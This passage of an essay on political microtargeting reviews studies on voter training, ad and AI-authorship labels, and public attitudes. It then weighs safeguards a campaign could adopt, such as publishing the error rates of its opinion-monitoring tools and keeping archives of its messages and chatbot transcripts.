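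A political party is normally neither a business nor a government, so on a plain reading the prohibition does not cover the campaigns that the warning describes. It would cover a company selling them monitoring software. Becker and colleagues put the data online and describe no way to check who downloads it. A finished classifier does not show which examples it was trained on, so they would probably learn of a breach only if somebody admitted it. Becker thanks the criminal police office of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia for its support, which shows that public authorities take an interest in this research, though not that the police will use the dataset.

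Sucu and colleagues recommend that anyone who infers political views should disclose it, let people opt out and accept oversight. Niu and Zhang advise against inferring personal beliefs from sparse or indirect text. The recommendations are sensible, but neither group can enforce them on people who use its methods. Licences also do much less to restrict campaigns now that a campaign can prompt a general language model instead of training a classifier on labelled posts.

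### Training people and warning them

If campaigns can get round the rules for providers, another approach is to help voters recognise what campaigns are doing. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers, Pachur and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, ran two online experiments with 828 people in total. Participants had to identify which advertisements were aimed at their own personality, as introverts or extraverts. Filling in a short questionnaire about their extraversion beforehand improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, even without feedback on their answers. Reading a description of the trait did not help.

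The result is encouraging because a questionnaire is cheap and makes people think about their own weak points, which a manipulative campaign would otherwise know better than they do. But the questionnaire covered the same trait the advertisers had used. A worried parent who had learned that she was an introvert would be no better prepared for a message that exploited her fear for a sick child. People would also have to take the questionnaire, and those who volunteer are probably already on their guard. Most importantly, the experiments measured whether people could spot a targeted advertisement, and people can still be persuaded by an advertisement they recognize as targeted.

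Carrella and colleagues measured persuasion directly and found that advertisements matched to people's personalities kept their advantage despite pop-up warnings. Perhaps people ignored the warnings, or accepted them and thought the advertisement made a good point anyway. The advantage was also small in related experiments by Simchon and colleagues, so a study would need a very large sample to rule out the possibility that a warning halves it. Still, there is no good evidence that a warning is enough to protect people.

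Dobber, Kruikemeier, Helberger and colleagues (2023), in *Shielding citizens?*, tested advertising labels modelled on European and American proposals in an online experiment with 1,331 people. Two of the labels made people more aware that the advertisement was trying to persuade them. The chance that the labels made the advertisement less effective was slim.

Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a different label in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI wrote it, others that a human expert wrote it, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

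These labels fail if they are meant to make campaigns less persuasive. They could still be worthwhile for helping people know whom they are dealing with, and a voter who knows that a message came from an AI and finds its argument sound has no reason to reject it. A label that identifies the sponsor or the targeting criteria makes influence less hidden, even if it changes nobody's vote. It doesn't correct misleading claims, which can still leave people with opinions that fail Zaller's test.

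### What the public accepts

Surveys have found that most people dislike political targeting. *Americans Roundly Reject Tailored Political Advertising* (Turow, Delli Carpini, Draper and colleagues, 2012) reported that 86% of American adults did not want political advertising tailored to their interests, well before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), the Pew Research Center found that 75% of American social media users accepted platforms using their data to recommend local events, but only 37% accepted its use to show them political campaign messages.

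Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen, Hertwig and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Germany, Britain and the United States for *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*. In all three countries people objected to personalised political campaigning, and their attitudes did not depend on their politics. Between 64% and 75% of respondents found personalised services more acceptable than the data collection those services require.

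Such agreement across party lines is unusual, and it gives campaigns a reason to promise restraint publicly. But the surveys asked about targeting in general, and someone who objects to "personalised political campaigning" might still be glad to hear from a candidate about their daily bus route. Voters also cannot punish targeting they never find out about, so their disapproval puts little pressure on campaigns unless campaigns disclose what they do.

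### What a campaign could adopt

Reporting only totals is the easiest promise to make, and X, OpenAI and Anthropic all permit it, but it protects people only if done with care. For example, a dashboard might show that 12 of 20 people posting in a village oppose a mask rule. If one person joins the discussion the next day and the figure becomes 13 of 21, anyone who knows who joined also knows that person's view. Reporting only percentages rounded to the nearest 5% would hide it, because both days would show 60%. With such care, reporting only totals protects privacy, but it doesn't prevent crafted talk.

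Publishing error rates has the most technical evidence behind it, because tests have repeatedly found that stance tools distort totals. The tool from the earlier example flags 80% of opponents and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. A party that estimated the 15% from only 200 posts by non-opponents would know it to within about 5 points. If the tool then reported 28% opposition, the true share could be from 13% to 26%, even if the party knew the 80% exactly. Checking 2,000 such posts would narrow the range to 18% to 22%. A campaign that published the range would find it harder to claim support it lacked.

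The campaign would need to report errors separately for sarcastic or indirect posts, with human readers checking a sample, because accuracy depends heavily on how directly people write. Publishing a model's own confidence scores would not be enough, since Niu and Zhang also found that language models were often confident when they were wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether publishing error rates makes campaigns more careful, so the evidence that this practice is needed is stronger than the evidence that it works.

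A public record of every message version, including those that lost in testing, would let voters see what a party had told other people. It should also list the dates and intended audience of each version. Meta's archive allowed a student to find the contradictory advertisements about Harris and Israel, but the group ran them knowing that the archive existed, so the prospect of exposure did not deter it. A party could also leave versions out of its own record, whereas EU law at least requires disclosure for paid political advertisements.

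Chatbots make such a record difficult because each conversation is different. One proposal is for a campaign that held 20,000 conversations to publish the instructions it gave the bot and a random sample of transcripts, with names and identifying details removed. Readers could then check whether the bot had promised different things to different people.

One possible measure is to separate the people who monitor opinion from those who choose audiences. The monitoring team would send its totals to the policy staff, who would decide whether to change the programme. The message team would see the finished policy but no data on who was anxious or angry. Campaign Nucleus advertises the opposite arrangement, in which insight goes straight to outreach.

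If monitoring and message writing were separated, the message team would also lose information it could use honestly, such as the fact that voters misunderstand who has to enforce the rule. Separation would not stop manipulation that needs no monitoring data, such as the contradictory advertisements about Harris. A party could test the idea by randomly choosing which of its local branches separate the two jobs, then comparing the messages from the two groups. The smallest branches could not take part, because the same volunteer does both jobs.
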